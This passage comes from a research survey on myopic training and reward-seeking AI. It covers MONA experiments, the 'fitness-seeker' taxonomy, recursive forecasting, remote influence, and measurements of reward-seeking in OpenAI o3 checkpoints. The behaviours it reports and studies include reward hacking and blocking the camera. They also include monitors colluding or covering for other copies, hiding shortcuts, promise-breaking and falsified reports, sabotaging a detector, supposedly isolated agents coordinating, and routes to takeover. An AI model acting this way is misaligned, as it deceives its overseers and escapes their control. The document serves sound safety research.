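In the camera experiment, the approval came from an exact calculation of what a well-behaved agent would achieve, which real overseers don't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), the independent researcher Nathan Heath replaced this calculation with approval that a program learns from examples.

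Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded runs. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to a run with the intended behavior, and the other the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first number minus the second, so an action with estimates of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.4. These are the results of Heath's best run with learned approval beside those of the original experiment with neural networks:

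| Training | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are only limited confirmation of the published contrast, because Heath took them from the original team's released data and didn't repeat the training. He did rerun the value iteration version.

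The safe-looking result in the third row comes from an agent that mostly failed to do anything. Its average return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets for wandering around until time runs out. An agent that can't push one box into the hole can't carry out a longer plan to push in two. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. With more training, the agent might learn the task, or it might learn to block the camera. Heath says the result doesn't show whether the overseer restrained the agent or gave a signal too weak to teach it anything.

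So the original result depended heavily on the exact approval. Someone who already has a formula for the value of good behavior has solved most of the problem of supervising the agent. Heath's classifiers are also proxies trained on limited data, and a more capable agent could learn to exploit them within a single step.

### What a MONA agent may still want

MONA covers only half of the 2019 idea, because it restricts what training rewards but does not check how the resulting model reasons. In the terms that Hubinger, Ngo, Shah and Demski had settled on by 2020, it is myopic training, which may or may not produce a model with myopic cognition.

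Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge this in the blog post. An agent's goals need not match its reward. During a task it might think about those goals, realize that it will make further choices, and pick a single action that commits its later selves to the course it prefers. MONA gives it no reward for this, but training that selects agents for being good at their work might also select ones that think this is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues don't think this has to happen, but they call it a reasonable concern and trace it largely to discussions such as Ngo's 2020 post.

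In a discussion of *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Steve Byrnes rejected MONA mainly because he expected it to produce less capable AI. He also shared the worry that a setup that seems like it should give an AI only short-term desires may accidentally give it long-term ones too.

Another commenter compared the agent at successive steps to successive generations in an economic model. Each generation maximizes its own utility and can predict what the next will do, but doesn't value what the next one gets. Such generations can end up in a prisoner's dilemma or try to limit what their successors can do. A researcher replied that a good overseer should keep these conflicts small by approving steps that serve a common plan, though a bad enough overseer might not.

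Readers also asked why the team was working on reward hacking when many alignment researchers worry more about scheming (essentially deceptive alignment). The team answered that safely automating alignment research requires solving reward hacking first, because good research is so hard to specify. They thought MONA might help with scheming too, but only indirectly, by giving models less reason to encode their reasoning, which would make a scheming model easier to catch.

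## 2025 to 2026: models that seek reward only in the short term

By 2026 some researchers suspected that ordinary training was already producing myopic models, whereas in 2019 myopia had been a property to build in deliberately and verify. On this hypothesis, a trained model mainly seeks a high score for what it is doing now. It is misaligned, because a high score isn't the same as good work, but it lacks the long-term goal that deceptive alignment requires.

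### Reward-seekers and their horizons

In January 2026, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get safe work out of AI systems that may be misaligned, published *Fitness-Seekers*. It described several types of "fitness-seeker", its author's earlier term for a model whose main goal is to do well by whatever standard selects it. The classic type is the reward-on-the-episode seeker, which takes whatever action leads to the most reward in the current episode. Other types aim for the highest return on a single action, or aim to be the version that the company deploys. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* uses "myopic fitness-seeker" for a model whose main goal is reward, influence or some other form of fitness within a short period of calendar time.

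Redwood Research chose the phrase "reward on the episode" to match Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming, which distinguished goals that concern only what happens before an episode ends from goals that extend beyond it. Having a beyond-episode goal is close to the first condition that Hubinger and colleagues set for deceptive alignment in 2019. A reward-on-the-episode seeker and a schemer may both work hard for reward, but the seeker wants the reward itself, while the schemer wants it as a means of keeping its goal and gaining influence later.

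An episode here is the set of actions that share a reward, and it may not match one conversation. If a company rewards a model once for writing a program and separately for admitting any shortcuts it took, the writing and the admission are two episodes. During the second, a reward-on-the-episode seeker has no incentive to protect the reward for the program.

### Why training might produce them

Suppose that three models score equally well in training. One wants reward, one is a schemer that wants reward in order to gain power later, and one has a set of narrower habits that together produce good scores. Because their scores are equal, the outcome depends on what else training favors. Redwood Research argues that training may reinforce a single goal more often than separate habits, because the goal applies in every situation. That favors the first two models. But the schemer also has to check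 whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. During training the answer is always yes, so the check never improves its score, and training may remove it, leaving a model that simply wants reward.

Like Hebbar's calculation, this argument is about which model is simpler, and nobody has measured the difference. Redwood Research considers the outcome far from certain. Developers may be able to avoid it through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it is allowed to exploit flaws in the scoring. An obedient model can then score about as well as a reward-seeker.

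A model that wants reward may want it for more than its own episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* points out that people usually write about an AI under a single name, and that companies train their models to have a consistent character. Early in reinforcement learning, a model's idea of itself may therefore include every copy that shares its parameters, and it may want reward for all of them.

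Whether training corrects this depends on how much the episodes affect one another. A model that cares about all its episodes might hide a shortcut when asked to confess, so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploited. It then gets less reward for the confession, and training pushes it either to care only about the current episode or to suppress such behavior until it is safe. If episodes never interact, far-sighted plans earn no extra reward in training, but caring about other episodes doesn't reduce the model's reward either, so training doesn't push the model to stop caring about them.

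The post tentatively estimates a 55% chance that reward-seekers in the near future will care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that they will care about later episodes and protect that goal during training, and a 20% chance that they will care about later episodes but not protect the goal. So even on this estimate, there is a 45% chance that they won't be myopic in the sense that matters for deceptive alignment. The short-term and long-term goals are also so similar that a model might drift from one to the other by changing only what it counts as itself.

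### What a short horizon prevents

A reward-on-the-episode seeker has little reason to hide its goal until deployment, so developers may be able to expose it with an "honest test". They truthfully offer the model full control of its own parameters and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then not deploy it. It makes the same choice as the agent with γ = 0 in the two-period table, which goes straight to corner B.

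However, the model may not believe the offer. Developers also take a risk if they respond to a failure by training the model until it passes. They may get a model that distrusts such offers, or one that wants to be deployed and therefore hides what it wants. Redwood Research considers the second kind much harder to notice and more likely to take over eventually.

A short horizon should also help when one copy of a model monitors another. A schemer might cover for the other copy because they share a goal. A monitor that wants only its own reward gains nothing by doing so, and may lose reward if developers discover what it left out. This protection fails once attacks are too subtle for developers to recognize, because the monitor then has no reason to expect a reward for reporting them.

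The risk that the model will try to seize control depends largely on how long it thinks its episode is. If it gets its reward after writing one small program, it has little time to disempower anyone, but if it treats a whole deployment as one episode, seizing control may become a practical way to get a high reward. Companies could give separate agents small tasks, but the agents would then probably work together less well.

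MONA might shorten the horizon to a single action. It scores each action separately, which favors a model that seeks a high return on its present action over one that seeks reward for the whole episode. Redwood Research suggests that developers could then set the approval to zero for real tasks and give one reward at the end. Every action would have the same return, so the model's actions would all work towards completing the task even though each was chosen only for its own return.

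A model that cares only about the reward for its current action would find it nearly impossible to take over the world in one action, so it would have to collude with itself across actions. It could use early actions to help its later self gain control of the reward. If it reasoned strictly causally, it wouldn't return the favor, because the help would already have happened, and if it foresaw this, it would have no reason to help in the first place. But it would give up almost nothing by returning the favor, so even a slight inclination to do so might be enough. Redwood Research therefore doesn't find this obstacle very reassuring. It also notes that MONA may produce a mixture of other drives instead of a model that cares about single actions.

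Short-term goals may not last, either. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy of a model might pick up an ambitious long-term goal during deployment, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task. That copy has a reason to spread its goal through shared notes or memory, while a copy that only wants reward now has no similar reason. A few copies with long-term goals could therefore set the goals of many that started out myopic.

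### Getting long-term forecasts from a myopic model

Myopia can also make a model less useful. A myopic fitness-seeker tries to do well only where somebody can check the result soon. Safety research is hard to check, so the model may produce work that looks thorough but is wrong. Redwood Research calls this "Potemkin work" and regards it as perhaps the biggest drawback of fitness-seeking. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Hubinger argued about whether a myopic agent could do far-sighted work. A myopic fitness-seeker may be able to do such work but have no reason to try.

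Arun illustrates this with an imaginary model called Requiem. By August 2032, it forecasts events a month ahead better than the best human forecasters. When someone asks about an election three months away, it gives a polished argument, but events soon diverge from it in ways Requiem should have predicted. In training, developers could check only forecasts up to about a month ahead. For longer ones, another model scored how good the answer looked, so Requiem learned to make those answers look good.

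Recursive forecasting, which Redwood Research published in April 2026, divides the three months into steps that are short enough for Requiem to care about:

| Date | What the model has to forecast | What decides its reward |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | What it will say on September 7 | Its September answer |
| September 7 | What it will say on October 7 | Its October answer |
| October 7 | Who will win the election | The result on November 7 |

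Only the last forecast is compared with the election. The October model gets its reward within a month, so it does best by giving its honest probability. The September model has to predict that probability. Suppose that, given the information it has in September, the October forecast for one candidate is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. Under a quadratic score its best answer is the average, 70%, which is also the candidate's chance of winning given that information. The same reasoning applies in August, so the August answer is an honest forecast for November even though each model predicts only one month ahead.

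The method closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard way to train a program to estimate future reward. The program changes its estimate V(s) for the present situation s according to the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where s′ is the next situation, r is the reward received on the way there and α sets the size of the adjustment. In the election example, s is August 7, s′ is September 7, r is 0 and γ is 1. If the August forecast is 0.60, the September forecast is 0.70 and α is 0.1, the August estimate moves to 0.61. Temporal-difference learning makes the program better at forecasting. Recursive forecasting is mainly meant to give an already capable model a reason to use its ability. Developers explain the scheme to the model, and Arun hopes that it may work fairly well even before any training.

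Small biases can add up along the chain. Suppose the model has an optimistic bias and raises each answer by two percentage points. The October forecast is then two points too high, the September model predicts that forecast and adds two more, and the August forecast ends up six points too high. Under a logarithmic score, the bias can grow exponentially. Training should reduce the bias, because every extra two points counts as an error at that step. Ignorance about the election doesn't accumulate this way.

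Without the last comparison, the model could answer 50% every month and each forecast would match the next, so developers have to control the reward until the event has happened. If developers ask whether misaligned AIs will take over, the model may expect those AIs to give the rewards afterwards, and forecast whatever they would want. Arun suggests using the method only for events that will be settled well before any takeover, or asking about earlier warning signs, such as safeguards beginning to fail.

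The measurement also has to be sound. Suppose developers ask the forecaster which auditing method will work best, and judge this by how well each method finds flaws they planted in test models. The forecaster then has an incentive to name a method that does well on the test models, even if it misses real misalignment. The problem gets worse if developers train another system to obtain favorable forecasts, because that system may learn to tamper with the measurements. Forecasts that people act on can also be self-fulfilling.

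A model that doesn't expect to be scored as promised may go back to writing whatever looks good now. The method also doesn't help with a myopic model that seeks something other than reward, such as pleasing the person asking.

A reader of Arun's post proposed training on events that have already happened but are too recent to be in the model's training data. Developers could then score even a three-year forecast immediately. This seems a simpler way to teach long-range forecasting, but it may not give the model an incentive to forecast well when it can distinguish questions about the real future, because nobody can check those answers soon. The reader wasn't sure how the suggestion applied to myopic fitness-seekers.

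### Rewards from a distance

A model that seeks reward may work for anyone who can provide it. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* defines a remotely influenceable reward-seeker as one that responds to a distant party that can credibly increase its reward. The model and that party never have to communicate. Whoever holds power in the future could easily reward the models that helped them gain it, and a model that foresees this might help them now.

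The future party could reward the model in two ways. It could find a record of what the model did and reinforce that behavior retroactively. Or it could run simulations of the model's present situation and reward the simulated copies for cooperating, so that the model can't tell whether it is one of them. Redwood Research calls the second method "anthropic capture". It is the simulation argument from *Open Problems with Myopia*, with future AIs as the simulators and their own rise to power as the motive.

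Myopia protects against remote influence only when the payment is retroactive. The post on secret loyalties lists concern for reward beyond the current episode among the conditions for such influence, because a later payment otherwise wouldn't matter to the model. But a simulated copy of the model can get its reward within its own episode, so even a strictly myopic model may comply and could then behave as dangerously as a schemer.

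Arun notes that training discourages a model from giving worse answers to please imagined future AIs, but only when doing so reduces its reward. Redwood Research expects the incentive to please them to be strongest when a model is doing or monitoring high-stakes work, since many parties would want to influence the model's decisions.

One proposed remedy is to satiate the model by giving it most of the reward it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. The model then has less to gain from outside offers. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares an unsatisfied model to a hungry dog, which obeys a trainer who has food but is much less helpful if the trainer can't see it or if there is food elsewhere. However, satiation might make a model less productive, or give more influence to any ambitious goals it has besides reward.

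Another proposal is to train several copies in situations that look identical, with reward functions designed by different people, and to deploy only the copy that learned from the developers' rewards. Developers could also check a model's written reasoning and reject answers that take outside rewards into account. They could avoid keeping records of monitors' individual answers, so that nobody can reward a particular answer later, though this would not address simulations. Redwood Research also considers giving monitors false beliefs about who will end up in power, but expects undesirable side effects.

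These remedies can conflict with making myopic models more useful. Rewarding a model for long-term results may teach it to respond to distant incentives generally, including those that its developers don't control. Redwood Research therefore recommends that long-term rewards make up less than half of a model's incentives.

### Whether current models fit the description

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can lead models to seek reward from the grader, the automated process that scores them. This is hard to detect in ordinary behavior, because a model that seeks reward and a model that pursues its developers' goals act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

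The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and trained copies of each on invented documents. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who demand honesty. For others, the preferences were reversed. The copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, on a coding task that they could complete only by using it. They broke the promise at these rates:

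| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test on falsifying reports gave a similar contrast. The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders and a fictional European law, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little.

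They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The method also detected a large change in a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its scoring. For one coding habit, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points.

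The o3 versions had not gone through safety training, so the rates don't describe the released model. Evidence about newer models is less direct. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), cites Anthropic's finding of internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

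None of this shows that the models are myopic. A schemer that sought reward to protect a long-term goal would also follow the grader, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both myopic models and schemers. The evidence about the models' time horizons is limited and mixed. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* mentions a model, built to exploit its scoring, that sabotaged a detector of such behavior even though nobody would use the detector in that episode, which suggests concern for other episodes. The same post reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worried about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identified with that one conversation.

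In August 2026, two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a Redwood Research scientist reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated and coordinated during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents apparently did so in large part to learn how their work would be scored. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with caring only about reward in one's own episode, although some of these agents believed they had little left to lose. A training algorithm can treat episodes as independent even when agents can communicate between them, so developers have to establish that episodes are separate before relying on that separation for safety.
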